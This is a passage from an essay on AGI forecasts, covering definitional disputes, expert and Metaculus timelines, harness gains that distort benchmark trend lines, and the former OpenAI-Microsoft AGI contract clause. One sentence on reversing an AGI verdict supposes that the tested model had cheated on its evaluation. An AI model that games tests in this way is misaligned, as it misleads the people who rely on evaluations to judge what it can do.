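The panel's years apply only if a majority agrees before 2100, which the median expert and the median superforecaster each consider 80% likely. Allowing for the other 20% moves the experts' median to the late 2050s, if their typical answers can be combined in this way. The gap between the experts and Metaculus is therefore larger than the 20 years in the table.

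Different definitions could explain much of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive. A system could pass four fixed tests long before it outperformed strong professionals in every office job at an acceptable price. Wording alone can also make a large difference. In the AI Impacts survey, the median date for machines that could do every *task* was 2047, but the median for automating every *occupation* was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify by the difference in meaning between the two questions.

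Forecasters disagree even when they answer the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also predicted when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, as measured by METR. This question leaves little room for dispute about the meaning of AGI, but the median forecast was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the general public. The middle half of the experts' forecasts for AGI spans 26 years under one definition, so most of their uncertainty would remain even if everyone adopted it.

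The date of a forecast also matters. The panel answered before Astra's release, and the Metaculus forecasts in the table came after it. In August 2025, the median for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was July 2032, and it moved 20 months earlier in a little over a year.

The stronger Metaculus question may still be easier than most people's idea of AGI. Traders in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put the chance of this at 76%, but there are only seven of them, too few for the percentage to mean much. The market's creator worries that a rigid model that can't create new capabilities for itself might pass. That worry is reasonable, because the stronger question includes no test of whether a system learns from its work.

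80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews forecasts by five kinds of expert. It finds that every group has moved its estimates of AGI's arrival closer in recent years, and that no group seems especially reliable. Because the groups define AGI differently, a change of definition is unlikely to explain why their estimates all moved in the same direction.

### Old models on a trend line

Many forecasts extend a line through past scores, plotting each model at its release date. The gains that models make from later harnesses distort this line, because testers rarely retest old models.

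Here is an invented example. Training makes each year's model able to handle tasks four times as long as the last one could, and better harnesses double the length for every model each year. The longest tasks the models can complete are:

| Model released | In the harness of its own year | Retested in the 2026 harness |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| January 2025 | 8 hours | 16 hours |
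| January 2026 | 64 hours | 64 hours |

Task length doubles every four months in the first column of results and every six months in the second. If the target is 512-hour tasks, the first trend reaches it in January 2027 and the second in July 2027.

Forecasters can use the faster trend to predict the best complete system if harnesses keep improving at the same rate, but not to predict what training alone will achieve. Adding an allowance for future harnesses to that trend counts their improvement twice. The published score also understates the oldest model's ability, since its weights could handle four-hour tasks by 2026.

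Retesting could also make a trend steeper if newer models gain more from the same improvement, as they did from larger token budgets in AISI's cyber tests.

Few groups have retested old models in new harnesses, and each covered only one or two models. METR found no clear gain on software tasks, while Moghe and Chin found a very large one on puzzles. These tasks are too different for the results to be combined into a corrected trend. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models, which is closer to what a forecaster needs, but they varied the budget rather than the harness. A useful study would test models from a span of a few years in each new harness, using the same unpublished tasks.

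The choice of configurations also affects what a chart measures. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a Metaculus graph on which AI models were approaching the accuracy of the site's combined human forecast by May 2026. The graph includes models only as their developers supply them, without harnesses built for forecasting. It may therefore show AI overtaking people later than the best system did.

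Delays in testing have a similar effect. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. When the Forecasting Research Institute's survey opened on 20 April, the longest horizon METR had measured at 80% success was about 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR added a preview of the model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3 to 3.5 hours, so a model that existed before the survey began accounted for nearly all the growth that panellists expected by December.

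### The AGI clause

A dispute over when AGI arrived would have mattered much more to OpenAI and Microsoft than to forecasters, who stand to lose little more than points. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the companies' arrangement to 2019, when OpenAI wrote that it would license some "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology.

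For a long time OpenAI alone could decide when AGI had arrived, and Microsoft reportedly feared it would declare this too early (Fortune, 2025). A 2023 agreement reportedly set a test of $100 billion in profit. OpenAI's systems only had to be able to earn that much, so before the money came in, the two companies could have disagreed about whether the systems had reached AGI.

Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October 2025, an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Several things depended on AGI:

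- OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel had verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then too, or after 2030 if that came first.
- Microsoft's exclusive rights, including the exclusive right to offer OpenAI's API on its Azure cloud service, lasted until AGI.

*Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* (Edwards, 2025) describes the panel's decision as a trigger for major changes in how the two companies share technology and revenue. But Microsoft's rights to models and products ran through 2032 whatever the panel decided, and included models developed after AGI.

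OpenAI's announcement didn't name the panel's members or specify which configuration they would judge. OpenAI would have had reason to present its best harness, with safeguards off and an unlimited budget, because a positive verdict would end its payments. Microsoft would have had reason to insist on the product customers could buy. In the invented history, the panel could correctly have said yes in July 2029 if it accepted the outside team's harness, or no if it considered only the developer's own product.

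The October agreement had another gap of this kind. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before any declaration, its models would be subject to compute thresholds, which OpenAI described relative to the systems used to train leading models. If those thresholds counted only training compute, Microsoft could have given a model a better harness without bringing it any closer to the thresholds.

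The announcement also had no terms for reversing a verdict. One of the companies might have asked for a reversal if the developer had added a filter or retired the checkpoint, so that no system on sale still passed. That wouldn't make the verdict wrong, since the panel would have judged a particular system on a particular date. A company might also have asked for a reversal if the original evidence was faulty, for example because the model had cheated. The verdict should then be reversed, but OpenAI might already have stopped its payments and made deals with other cloud companies. A contract could reduce the damage by holding the disputed money in escrow until a second group had repeated the tests.

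A rejection by the panel would also have caused difficulties, because OpenAI could have declared AGI again with the same weights if someone later built a better harness. The published terms set no limit on how often it could do so.

The panel probably never had to decide any of this. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said the contractual definition of AGI and the process were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider.

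The April announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applied, and Brockman later confirmed this at the Astra launch. According to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026), he said there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore" and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The companies' main obligations to each other now end on fixed dates or at a fixed sum, whatever OpenAI's models can do by then.
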